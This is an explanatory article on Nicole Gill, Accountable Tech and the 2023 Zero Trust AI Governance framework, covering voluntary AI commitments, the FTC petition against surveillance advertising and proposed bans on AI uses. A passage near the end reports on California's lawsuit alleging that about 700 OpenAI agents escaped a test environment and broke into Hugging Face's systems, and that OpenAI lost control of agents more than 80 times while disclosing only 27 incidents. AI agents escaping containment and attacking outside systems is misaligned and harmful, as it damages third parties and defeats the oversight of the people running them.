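# Nicole Gill, Accountable Tech and the Zero Trust AI Governance framework

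## Nicole Gill, Accountable Tech and their case against self-regulation

Nicole Gill is an American political campaigner who co-founded Accountable Tech, a small advocacy group that from 2020 to 2025 pressed the US government to regulate the largest technology companies. In August 2023 the group published Zero Trust AI Governance, a framework for regulating artificial intelligence, with the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The framework's premise is that lawmakers should not take a company's word that its systems are safe. Gill and her colleagues drew this premise from their work on social media, where they had spent three years comparing companies' promises with their actions.

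Gill's background is in political campaigning rather than technology. Her official biography in Accountable Tech's *About Our Leadership* lists national campaigns on marriage equality, progressive tax reform and the defence of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. She did the tax work at Tax March, which grew out of the 2017 demonstrations calling on President Donald Trump to release his tax returns, and in Not One Penny, a coalition against tax cuts for the wealthy and corporations. This was coalition work aimed at legislators and voters, and she ran Accountable Tech in much the same way.

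Gill co-founded Accountable Tech with Jesse Lehrich, who had been the foreign policy spokesman for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jesse Lehrich*, helped manage its response to Russia's information operation. They launched the group in May 2020, six months before a presidential election, and its first large project was a list of steps for social media platforms to take before the vote. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the demands included appointing "poll watchers" to flag content and switching off algorithmic curation on Facebook and Twitter from October 20. Accounts with 250,000 or more followers would also have needed clearance to post about the election on election day.

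This was a request for self-regulation, meaning rules that companies set and police themselves, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Ann Ravel, a former chair of the Federal Election Commission who worked on the project, said Congress ought to pass laws but was not going to do so in two months. According to Accountable Tech's *About Our Impact*, some platforms added click-through prompts and limits on sharing, and Facebook and Twitter temporarily turned off some algorithmic tools. Three years later, the group complained that Facebook had cut its election integrity teams by 80%.

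From 2021, Accountable Tech called for legal rules more often than for voluntary action by companies. It popularised the term "surveillance advertising", meaning advertising targeted at people using data collected about their behaviour, and petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to ban it. In 2022 it helped set up Design It For Us, a youth coalition on online safety. Later it backed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

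### Money, partisanship and the closure

Accountable Tech was a registered trade name of North Fund, a nonprofit that runs campaigns under many names, as both the Daily Caller News Foundation and the Washington Examiner's *Democratic-tied dark money network Arabella Advisors behind 'youth' tech lobbying groups* reported. A trade name files no tax return of its own, so the available budget figures are for North Fund as a whole. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, puts North Fund's 2020 revenue at $66 million. More than half came from nonprofits managed by Arabella Advisors, a for-profit consultancy that works with left-leaning donors. In 2021 one of those nonprofits, the New Venture Fund, gave North Fund $12.9 million. These totals do not show how much reached Gill's group. In October 2023, however, the Ford Foundation approved $200,000 specifically for the Accountable Tech Education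 Fund, paid through the New Venture Fund, to organise labour, climate and technology groups around AI governance.

Conservative outlets objected to the group's politics and finances. In 2020, the Washington Times described it as a former Clinton staffer's effort to use the platforms against Trump. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Shape-Shifting DC Dark Money Group Disguising Liberal Campaigns Across the Country* listed it as one of North Fund's aliases. "Dark money" is political spending whose donors are hidden from the public.

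The complaint about donors has merit. North Fund's structure hides who paid for which campaign, which is awkward for a group that demanded transparency from Google and Meta. The charge of partisanship is at least half right. The group ran a campaign to keep Trump off Facebook permanently, and in 2025 it organised what it called a "Democratic trifecta letter" to state leaders. But it also worked for causes with support in both parties, such as California's 2022 children's design code, which passed unanimously. Lehrich came closest to replying when he told Axios in 2020 that on truth, hate or democracy, "being neutral is nothing to be proud of". The group did not answer the Daily Caller News Foundation's 2023 request for comment on its donors. These criticisms don't settle whether technology companies keep their promises, which people of any party can check.

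The group announced in August 2025 that it was winding down. In *A message from Accountable Tech*, Gill wrote that after five years the group would put its efforts into Design It For Us, a youth coalition, because young people had grown up with these products, had felt the harm first-hand and should lead the campaign. She did not mention a shortage of money or a defeat. She already sat on the coalition's advisory board, so the closure was closer to handing over to an offshoot than to giving up. Gill did not mention a next post, and none appears to be publicly documented.

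### Altman, Zuckerberg and the promise to behave

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, testified before a Senate subcommittee, where he asked to be regulated and was warmly received. According to Axios' *AI leaders* (2023), he requested a new federal agency to license AI work above a set level of capability, tests of potentially dangerous models before release, and independent audits.

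In *POV: Is OpenAI CEO Sam Altman the new Mark Zuckerberg?* (2023), an article for the business magazine Fast Company, Gill objected to lawmakers treating Altman to a bipartisan dinner when they should have been scrutinising his product. The title compares him to the head of Facebook (now Meta), who told Congress in 2018 that he was open to regulation. Congress then passed no general privacy law. Forbes quoted Gill's central sentence in *ChatGPT Could Leave Europe, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2023): "Lawmakers appear poised to trust Altman to self-regulate under the guise of 'innovation'".

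In an email to supporters a few weeks later, Gill wrote that companies call for regulation in general because it is good publicity, then spend heavily to defeat particular bills. She said the older companies had spent $230 million in 2022 opposing bipartisan antitrust legislation. As a newer example, she cited Altman, who soon after his Senate appearance described the European Union's proposed AI Act as "overregulating".

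The weak point in Gill's article is the word "self-regulate". Altman had asked for a licensing agency with mandatory tests and audits, which is far from self-regulation and fairly similar to what Gill's own group would propose that August. A fairer reading takes her article as a forecast that Congress would be charmed but pass nothing, and that the companies would become less enthusiastic once real rules were proposed.

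Much of that forecast has come true. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a position Fortune (2025) described as worlds apart from 2023. Back in Washington in 2026, he urged lawmakers to reject proposals to require federal approval before a model's release and to fund more testing instead, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. That is close to the reverse of the first item on his 2023 list. In any case, the federal government was relying largely on companies' goodwill. An executive order that President Trump signed that June asked them for 30 days' notice of powerful new models, Semafor reported.

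It is harder to say whether Altman was ever insincere, but the argument against self-regulation does not depend on it. If no rules bind them, an honest executive who changes his mind under competitive pressure leaves the public in the same position as a cynical one. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said he had really expected Congress to set a "basic framework" after 2023, and he attributed its failure to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation. Axios' *Sam Altman is starting to look a lot like Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), which made the comparison a year after Gill, also acknowledged that Altman had learned from Zuckerberg's mistakes and talked more openly about the risks of his work.

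### "No substitute" for law

On July 21, 2023, two months after the hearing, the White House produced the most prominent piece of AI self-regulation to date. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of safety promises known as the voluntary commitments. These included letting outsiders test their systems for security flaws, developing watermarks for AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and protecting the models from theft.

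Gill's response was more measured than her article on Altman. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), she applauded the Biden administration and called the measures "important first steps", but added that "voluntary safeguards are no substitute for comprehensive executive and legislative action". She argued that companies should have to prove their products safe before deployment. She also said that the government could, under its existing powers, immediately enforce the statutes against voter suppression and foreign election interference, declare that deceptive AI advertisements break the election commission's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, and use an FTC rulemaking on commercial surveillance that was already under way. Two of the framework's three principles are recognisable in this statement, which was published three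 weeks before the framework.

She made the same argument in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner with US AI Safety Institute* (2024), an article the group reposted, she stressed that the companies had to follow through. Her communications director, Bianca Recto, was blunter in *Microsoft president and Nvidia chief scientist testify in Senate AI hearings* (2023), saying that self-regulation by the big companies "looks a lot like their own self-interest".

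Gill's sharpest criticism was for the Senate. In September 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began a series of closed-door AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives, along with some labour and civil rights leaders. In May 2024 he and three colleagues turned the results into a roadmap for legislation that heavily emphasised public spending on AI research. Gill called the forums a "dream scenario for the tech industry" in *Advocates warn Schumer's AI 'roadmap' doesn't go far enough* (2024). Vanity Fair's *Why Congress's AI Plan Was Doomed From the Start* (2024) quoted her calling the roadmap "another proof point of Big Tech's profound and pervasive power" over policy. She wanted bills that dealt with the damage AI was already doing in communities.

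The group had prepared a "shadow report" with 13 other organisations to rival Schumer's official roadmap, and more than 50 groups and experts endorsed the report. Within hours of the roadmap's release, the group also held a Senate roundtable with Senator Cory Booker, where advocates asked for protections for workers, communities and the climate. The effort won press coverage, but neither it nor the roadmap produced the comprehensive federal law the advocates wanted.

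### Did the companies keep their word?

Gill's argument rests on the factual claim that technology companies routinely break voluntary promises. Accountable Tech set out its evidence in a memo, *The need for increased scrutiny ahead of Senate's first AI Insight Forum* (2023), the day before the first forum. The examples vary in quality.

The election example is the strongest. Facebook promised in 2020 to get better at finding threats and reducing misinformation. According to the memo, the company then let 650,000 posts questioning the election result stay up between election day and the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, and later shrank the teams responsible for this work.

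The YouTube example is weaker. After a $170 million fine for illegally collecting children's data, Google, which owns YouTube, agreed to stop selling personalised advertisements on children's videos. Four years later, researchers found evidence that it was still targeting children, and Google answered that advertisements for adults on such videos were useful because parents watch too. The memo calls this a direct contradiction. But advertisers can reach parents by choosing children's videos, without using anyone's personal data, so Google's answer is not an admission that it broke the agreement.

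The only AI example concerned OpenAI, which in March 2023 barred users from generating political messages aimed at particular demographic groups. The Washington Post found that the company had failed to enforce the ban for months. This is fair evidence against self-regulation, but the memo lists it under "recent voluntary commitments", even though the rule was OpenAI's own usage policy and predated the July promises to the White House.

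The group's best evidence was its own experiment. In July 2022, days after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion, Google promised to change its Location History feature, which logs where a user's phone has been. If its systems identified a visit to an especially personal place, such as an abortion clinic, a fertility centre or an addiction treatment facility, Google would delete the entry soon afterwards. Prosecutors in states that ban abortion could otherwise demand the data. To test the promise, Accountable Tech had testers carry a phone signed in to a Google account to a clinic, then check what data the account still held.

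According to the 2023 memo, the first round of tests found that Google by default kept Google Maps search queries and location data from short trips to clinics for 18 months. After further tests, Accountable Tech told supporters in an email that Google retained the location data about half the time.

The number of trips was small, so the 50% is a rough figure. Google rejected the finding and said it was deleting the visits that its systems identified. The wording of the promise partly supports that defence, since it doesn't cover search queries or visits the systems fail to recognise. But the defence helps Gill's case at least as much as it helps Google, because the company wrote the promise, chose the condition and ran the system that determined when it applied, while a woman who drove to a clinic had no way to know whether her visit had been deleted.

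In May 2025 the group used the same method on Instagram's Teen Accounts and reported that the default settings did not always provide the protection Meta advertises. A 2024 scorecard, in which none of ten platforms scored above 62% on election preparedness, is weaker evidence against self-regulation because it graded companies against the group's own recommendations rather than the companies' promises.

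The closest test for AI companies comes from outside the group. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies, the first seven signatories and nine later ones, on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was little more than 50%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure.

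The rubric measures disclosure, and sensible companies publish least about security, so a company that scored zero on securing its weights may still have guarded them. The scores do show that, two years on, an outsider could not confirm that many of the signatories had kept their promises. That finding is narrower than "Big Tech lies", but it supports Gill's position better because she wants companies to be required to produce evidence. The scores also varied, and OpenAI's 83% is hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary promises have no effect.

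### What voluntary measures can do

Ravel made the practical case for voluntary commitments in 2020, arguing that they are available when there is no law. Congress has passed no general AI statute since Altman's first testimony, and if the government had refused the 2023 commitments, it would have had nothing in their place. Commitments can also change faster than a statute when the technology changes. Public commitments also give outsiders a standard to measure companies against, and Accountable Tech could run its clinic test only because Google had said what it would do.

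In late 2026 the leading companies went well beyond what they had promised in 2023. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators can examine information that a company has not made public, which Wang and colleagues could not do.

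This is the best evidence against dismissing self-regulation entirely, and Gill's 2023 statement, with its phrase "important first steps", had left room for it. Still, both arrangements depend on the companies' consent. The companies chose the evaluators and agreed the terms, and a less careful competitor can refuse to admit any. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, seems to recognise this limit. He called for "mandatory safety testing" in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Critics of the large labs reply that such rules would benefit those labs, since smaller rivals would find compliance harder. That is a serious objection to particular rules, but it doesn't make voluntary promises more trustworthy.

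### The framework of August 2023

Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC released Zero Trust AI Governance on August 10, 2023, less than three weeks after the White House announcement. Lehrich, not Gill, spoke for Accountable Tech in the release.

The name "zero trust" comes from computer security. Older corporate networks checked users at the edge and trusted whatever was already inside. A zero-trust network verifies every request before allowing it, wherever it comes from. In policy, the idea is that regulators should not trust a company because of its reputation, its stated intentions or how its chief executive comes across before a Senate committee.

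The framework has three principles:

1. Government should start at once by vigorously enforcing the laws that already exist.
2. New rules should be bright-line rules, which plainly allow or forbid something, so that breaches are easy to identify.
3. At every stage of an AI system's life, the burden of proof should fall on the company to show that the system is not harmful.

Barack Obama included the framework in a reading list on AI, which gave it an audience few advocacy papers get. Accountable Tech used its September memo to present the framework as the alternative to the Senate relying on executives to answer its questions.

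The hostile coverage was milder than its headlines. The Blaze's *Left-wing dark money group pushes for AI regulations on 'unaccountable Big Tech'* listed the three principles accurately. It quoted the framework's comparison with the approval of new drugs and its caveat that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'" (the FDA is the US drug regulator). The article then discussed North Fund's donors and Accountable Tech's boycott campaign against Elon Musk's Twitter, but did not argue against the principles.

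## Enforcing existing law and the petition to ban surveillance advertising

The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), by Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, begins with the principle that government should enforce existing laws first because "time is of the essence". The three groups saw technology executives' calls for a new AI agency as a delaying tactic. They argued that no existing law exempts AI, so officials could act at once. According to CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework*, the FTC and three other federal bodies had pledged that April to "vigorously enforce their collective authorities" and monitor automated systems.

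The groups named four routes: anti-discrimination law, consumer protection law, competition law, and lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a landlord who does so breaks the Fair Housing Act, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Consumer protection law covers scams, privacy abuses and false claims about what an AI product can do. Competition law covers practices such as tying, where a company requires customers who want one product to take another as well.

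Lawsuits over AI harms raise the question of whether Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers generative AI. The groups held that it should not, and noted that the legislators who wrote the law agreed. A chatbot composes its own text rather than hosting other people's words as a forum does. A company could reply that its model only recombines what other people wrote. That argument has some force when a chatbot summarises a web page, but very little when it invents an accusation. The groups expected defamation cases against ChatGPT to test whether Section 230 applies, but OpenAI won the best known case, brought by the Georgia radio host Mark Walters, in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, without a ruling on Section 230.

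They also praised the FTC's remedy of making a company delete algorithms trained on "ill-gotten data". If a regulator only fines the company or makes it erase the data, the company keeps what it built from them. In 2021 the FTC settled on these terms with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. A general-purpose chatbot would be a harder case, because the improper data might be only a small part of its training material, and a regulator would have to decide whether that justified deleting the whole model.

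### The case against surveillance advertising

Accountable Tech's main attempt to use existing powers was a petition asking the FTC to ban surveillance advertising. The group announced it in September 2021 (Accountable Tech, 2021), two years before the framework. The FTC's copy has a filing stamp from that December.

Accountable Tech also says that it "coined the term" surveillance advertising in the spring of 2021. This is doubtful, because the media scholar Matthew Crain published *Profit over Privacy: How Surveillance Advertising Conquered the Internet* that same year, and academic histories take much longer than a few months to write. The group can more credibly claim to have made the phrase a campaign slogan, backed by a coalition of more than 50 organisations.

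The petition rested on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and, separately, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Gill and Lehrich (2021), in *Petition for Rulemaking to Prohibit Surveillance Advertising*, chose the first provision, although online tracking seems to fit the second, which protects consumers. The competition route was faster because Congress had attached slow extra procedures to consumer protection rules in 1975 and left competition rules alone, but it required them to show harm to competition as well as to privacy.

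Their argument starts from the tendency of digital markets to "tip", leaving one company with nearly all the users. Until then, companies have to treat users well. Facebook's 2005 privacy policy promised not to use cookies to collect private information. In November 2007, when it still had serious rivals, Facebook launched Beacon, which recorded what people did on other companies' websites. Users protested and sued, and Mark Zuckerberg apologised within a month or so. By early 2014 Myspace and most of the other rivals had gone. Facebook then announced that it would track people through the "Like" buttons that publishers had installed on their sites, which it had repeatedly said it would not do.

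Gill and Lehrich treated this loss of privacy as a price increase. Facebook's revenue per American user rose from about $5 in the first half of 2011 to $101 in the first half of 2021, which they called a 20-fold price hike. This is the weakest number in the petition, because advertisers paid that money and it would also have risen if people had spent more time on Facebook or if advertisements had worked better. The Beacon episode is much better evidence, because it shows Facebook backing down when it faced competition and going ahead when it did not.

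Next, a dominant company combines data from its different businesses, as Google can with YouTube, Gmail and its advertising tools. This gives it an advantage in each new market that newcomers can't match. It then uses exclusive deals to keep rivals out. As it gains users, it collects more data, which attracts more advertisers, and smaller companies copy the tracking to survive. According to the petition, Google, Facebook and Amazon controlled roughly 90% of the US online advertising market.

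Gill and Lehrich cited a 1934 Supreme Court case as a precedent. A company called Keppel had sold candy to children through a kind of lottery, and the court let the FTC stop it, partly because more scrupulous candy makers were losing business. On this view, a method of competition can be unfair because it rewards the companies most willing to exploit customers.

The rule they wanted would have barred online platforms from using personal data, including browsing history and anything a company had inferred about a person, to decide who sees an advertisement. Search advertisements, which respond to what someone has just typed, would have stayed legal, as would contextual advertisements, which match the page (running shoes beside an article about marathons). They also proposed a narrower version that would have let a website use what it learned from its own visitors, but not pass the data to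 other businesses or combine it with data from other sources, such as an email service. Under this version, only the largest platforms would have faced a complete ban on using personal data for targeting.

### Small businesses and free services

On December 27, 2021, the FTC asked for public comments on the petition, according to Hunton's *FTC Seeks Comments on Accountable Tech's Petition for Rulemaking*. A month later, Accountable Tech's *Dozens of Key Stakeholders Formally Urge FTC to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2022) listed about 30 supporters, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, Amnesty International and Consumer Reports. Another was Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had once led Google's advertising business but by then ran a competing search engine and stood to gain from a ban. Eshoo and Booker (2022), two Democrats in Congress who had just introduced a bill with the same aim, also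 wrote in support. The Consumer Federation of America said the FTC should act because the bill might well not pass.

Opponents said a ban would hurt the people it was meant to help. The IAB, the online advertising industry's trade body, told the FTC that several million businesses depend on internet advertising to find and keep customers, and that data-driven advertising helps competition (IAB 2022). Targeting lets a new company with a small budget advertise only to the few people likely to buy from it, while a famous brand can afford to advertise to everyone. Advertisers also argued that targeting pays for free online content, and that a ban would endanger trillions of dollars of US economic output, according to Next TV's *Advertisers to FTC*.

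The claim that this rule would cost trillions is hard to take seriously. According to the petition, all US spending on online advertisements in 2020 came to $140 billion, so an estimate in the trillions must include much commerce that would continue with search and contextual advertisements. Supporters argued that free services could continue too, since contextual advertising had paid for many small publications before tracking became the norm. Accountable Tech's campaign Main Street Against Big Tech also recruited small business owners to describe how the platforms had mistreated them.

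None of this fully answers the small-business objection. A shop that sells left-handed guitars may do fine with search advertisements, but a company whose customers don't yet know its product exists will have more trouble reaching those customers. Gill and Lehrich partly conceded the problem when they wrote that their narrower rule had the benefit of "still preserving a source of revenue for smaller publishers". The narrower rule was easier to defend because it targeted the pooling of data across businesses, which was also the core of their competition argument.

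### A notice but no rule

In August 2022 the FTC published a notice on "commercial surveillance", the business of collecting, analysing and profiting from information about people. In *A look back on Accountable Tech's year*, Gill (2022) counted the notice among the year's successes and noted that the agency had cited the petition in its announcement. But it was only an advance notice, which an agency uses to ask questions before it has drafted anything. The FTC had also chosen to use its consumer protection powers, whose slow procedures the petition was designed to avoid.

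The FTC had still not proposed a rule three years later. Its *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that September, listed a "proposed" rule on earnings claims but only a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance, citing just the 2022 notice for the latter. The proceeding was still formally open but had no draft text. By then the agency was looking for rules to narrow or repeal, and it seems very unlikely to revive the proceeding under its present leadership.

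The slow procedures don't fully explain the failure. In November 2022, less than three months after the surveillance notice, the FTC issued another advance notice, on hidden fees. It became a final rule in January 2025 and took effect in May, though the FTC had narrowed it to event tickets and short-term lodging. The FTC could finish a narrow rule with an obvious culprit within one presidential term, but the surveillance rule, which concerned the business model of much of the internet, did not reach a first draft.

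### Can the FTC ban a method of competition?

The faster route would probably have been challenged in court, and Gill and Lehrich had anticipated the doubts about it. Section 6 of the FTC Act lets the agency "make rules and regulations" to carry out the law, and a federal appeals court in Washington held in 1973 that this covers rules about business conduct. The FTC had used the power only once to make a competition rule, in 1967, for men's and boys' clothing, but Gill and Lehrich argued that disuse had not ended the power.

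The FTC's power to make competition rules was tested in a case about non-compete clauses, which stop workers from leaving for a rival. In May 2024 the agency banned nearly all of these clauses as an unfair method of competition. Ryan, a tax services firm, sued in Texas. In *Ryan LLC v. FTC*, decided that August, Judge Ada Brown held that Section 6 allows the FTC to make rules about its own procedures but not to outlaw business practices. She also found the ban unreasonably broad. Her order blocked the rule nationwide two weeks before it would have taken effect.

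Both holdings would count against a blanket ban on surveillance advertising. The petition had also cited scholarship that relied on *Chevron*, the doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in June 2024. Still, the legal question is not fully settled, because a federal judge in Pennsylvania had upheld the FTC's power a month before Brown rejected it, and the FTC gave up before an appeals court resolved the conflict. It gave up on September 5, 2025, according to *FTC*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's list of the agency's actions. The agency formally withdrew the rule in February 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026).

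The consumer protection route also has risks. According to Orrick, courts threw out two rules because the FTC had skipped a required step. One covered car dealers' sales tactics, and the other was the 2024 changes meant to make subscriptions easier to cancel. Anyone who revives the surveillance rule will have to follow every step, which will take several years and require the agency to stay interested.

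### Who runs the agency

The petition suited the FTC of 2021 unusually well. Lina Khan, its new chair, had co-written a law review article arguing for competition rules, which Gill and Lehrich cited repeatedly. By 2025 the chair was Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the agency's non-compete rule.

In March 2025 President Trump also dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Federal law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the administration alleged none of these. It told Slaughter that her service was "inconsistent with" its priorities. A lower court ruled for her, citing a 1935 precedent. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court overturned that precedent 6–3 and upheld the dismissal, as NPR reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

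Elections have always changed the FTC's priorities, since the president chooses the chair. The ruling makes the change faster and more complete, because a president no longer has to keep commissioners from the other party until their terms end. Policies that rest on an agency's reading of an old law are especially easy to reverse. In September 2026 the FTC rescinded a 2021 statement that had applied its health data breach rule to health apps, MLex (2026) reported. A future president who shared Gill's views could reverse such decisions just as quickly. But the first principle was supposed to be the quick and reliable part of the framework, and at the federal level it now depends heavily on who is president.

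### The courts and the states

Antitrust litigation was more successful. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising technology markets, the tools publishers use to sell ad space and the exchanges where it is auctioned. The Justice Department had sued under President Biden and continued the case under Trump. Gill called the decision a "massive victory" in a CBS 19 News report that Accountable Tech listed on its website. The ruling supported much of the petition's account of Google, which ran the auctions while also representing buyers and sellers in them.

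The case also supports the petition's complaint that lawsuits are "too slow and too narrowly focused". The government needed more than two years to win, and then had to argue separately about the remedy. The Justice Department asked Brinkema to make Google sell its ad exchange, while Google offered to make its tools work better with competitors' products. Either remedy would change who profits from the auctions, which could help campaigners who want lower fees for publishers, but neither would stop anyone from using personal data to target advertisements.

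State attorneys general from both parties have become the most active enforcers against AI companies. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The legal grounds include negligence, strict liability (responsibility for a harmful product even without carelessness) and alleged violations of the state's deceptive trade practices law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). These cases rely on state law, so their future depends partly on whether Congress overrides it.

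California's suit is the closest match to the first principle. Rob Bonta, the state's Democratic attorney general, filed it on November 16, 2026, over an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and broke into the platform's systems. Bonta invoked two laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

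The fraud claim can turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it had strong safeguards while it tested models it knew were dangerous. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court agrees that this misled people, the company will pay for not acting as it said it did, which is what Gill had wanted since the Google location tests. A company could protect itself from a fraud claim by promising less, but that would not defeat the nuisance claim, which concerns the danger itself.

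Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The argument about being singled out is a reason to investigate the other laboratories too. The argument about its reports is a fairer defence, since a company sued over what it reveals may reveal less next time, although Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI revealed too little.

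The money at stake may be small. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities Bonta sued, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $400,000. A court could count differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and Bonta also wants any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders he is seeking matter more, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but he could ask for them only after an attack.

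## Fixed prohibitions on AI uses, data practices and election deepfakes

The second principle of Zero Trust AI Governance calls for bright-line rules, largely because Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC expected self-regulation to fail, along with any law that leaves the important steps to industry. They had in mind regimes built on audits, especially audits that a company carries out itself or buys from a contractor. They thought such regimes looked strict but in practice strengthened the largest companies, burdened small ones and made it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

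One argument for fixed prohibitions is that an auditor who hopes for another contract has little reason to look for problems. Facebook's history supports this. A privacy settlement with the FTC, final in 2012, required the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. It hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the controls were working. By then Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained Facebook users' data.

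A ban leaves less room for this. If the law forbids shops to use face recognition on customers, an inspector only has to check whether a shop uses it. Ben Winters of EPIC, who co-wrote the framework, told CyberScoop that companies need specific rules about "what they can and can't do". The three groups wanted independent audits after release as well as prohibitions.

### Five banned uses and the European list

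The groups named five uses of AI that they considered incompatible with human rights:

- emotion recognition, which infers people's state of mind from their faces, voices or bodies
- predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it
- remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd
- social scoring, which rates people on their general behaviour
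- fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers, including independent contractors (so a delivery app could not drop a courier without a human looking at the case)

The European Union has since adopted bans that partly overlap with the American list. Its AI Act has prohibited eight categories of AI practice since February 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

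| Use the framework would ban | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Banned in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Banned if a system predicts a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Remote biometric identification in public | Banned for police in real time, with exceptions such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
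| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Fully automated hiring, firing and management | Allowed, under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems |

The European list also has items that the American one lacks, such as a ban on building face databases by scraping the internet. It grew again in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, it added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on December 2, 2026. The framework had asked for a ban on spreading deepfake sexual images without consent, and Congress made that a federal crime in 2025 with the Take It Down Act. (A deepfake is an image, recording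 or video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person.)

It is too early to say whether the European bans are as easy to administer as bright-line rules are supposed to be. AI Law Wiki reported no known formal enforcement action under them as of April 2026, fourteen months after they took effect.

### Useful applications and yesterday's problems

The main objection to fixed bans is that they block useful applications and become outdated. Emotion recognition could help an autistic person read a colleague's expression, and face recognition can find a lost child, but the framework has no exceptions for either. European legislators wrote exceptions into their bans, which made the rules less clear because somebody now has to decide whether each police search qualifies.

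In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, called state deepfake laws a noble effort but said that legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems".

Lehrich answered a cruder version of this argument in 2023. In Accountable Tech's release announcing the framework, he dismissed as "fiction" the idea that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate, and said that the scale of its possible effects was a reason to hurry. That responds to people who want no rules, but it doesn't help much against someone who wants flexible ones.

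A better answer is that most of the bans on the list apply to uses rather than techniques, so a law against social scoring covers whatever kind of model produces the score. Europe's experience also suggests that a list can be kept up to date, since legislators added the ban on fake intimate images less than two years after the Act came into force, though Congress is rarely that quick. On useful applications, the groups reply only that some uses are intolerable in any circumstances. This is persuasive for social scoring but much less so for emotion recognition.

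### Personal data

The next set of prohibitions would stop companies from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for another or passing it on. The toughest rule would let a company collect or process sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary to provide a product the person had asked for. A running app could use a customer's heart rate to show her how hard she had trained, but not to develop an unrelated product. The groups took their definition of sensitive data from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan 2022 bill that never reached a vote in the full House. They also wanted to ban surveillance advertising and the use of biometric data in education, workplaces, housing and hiring.

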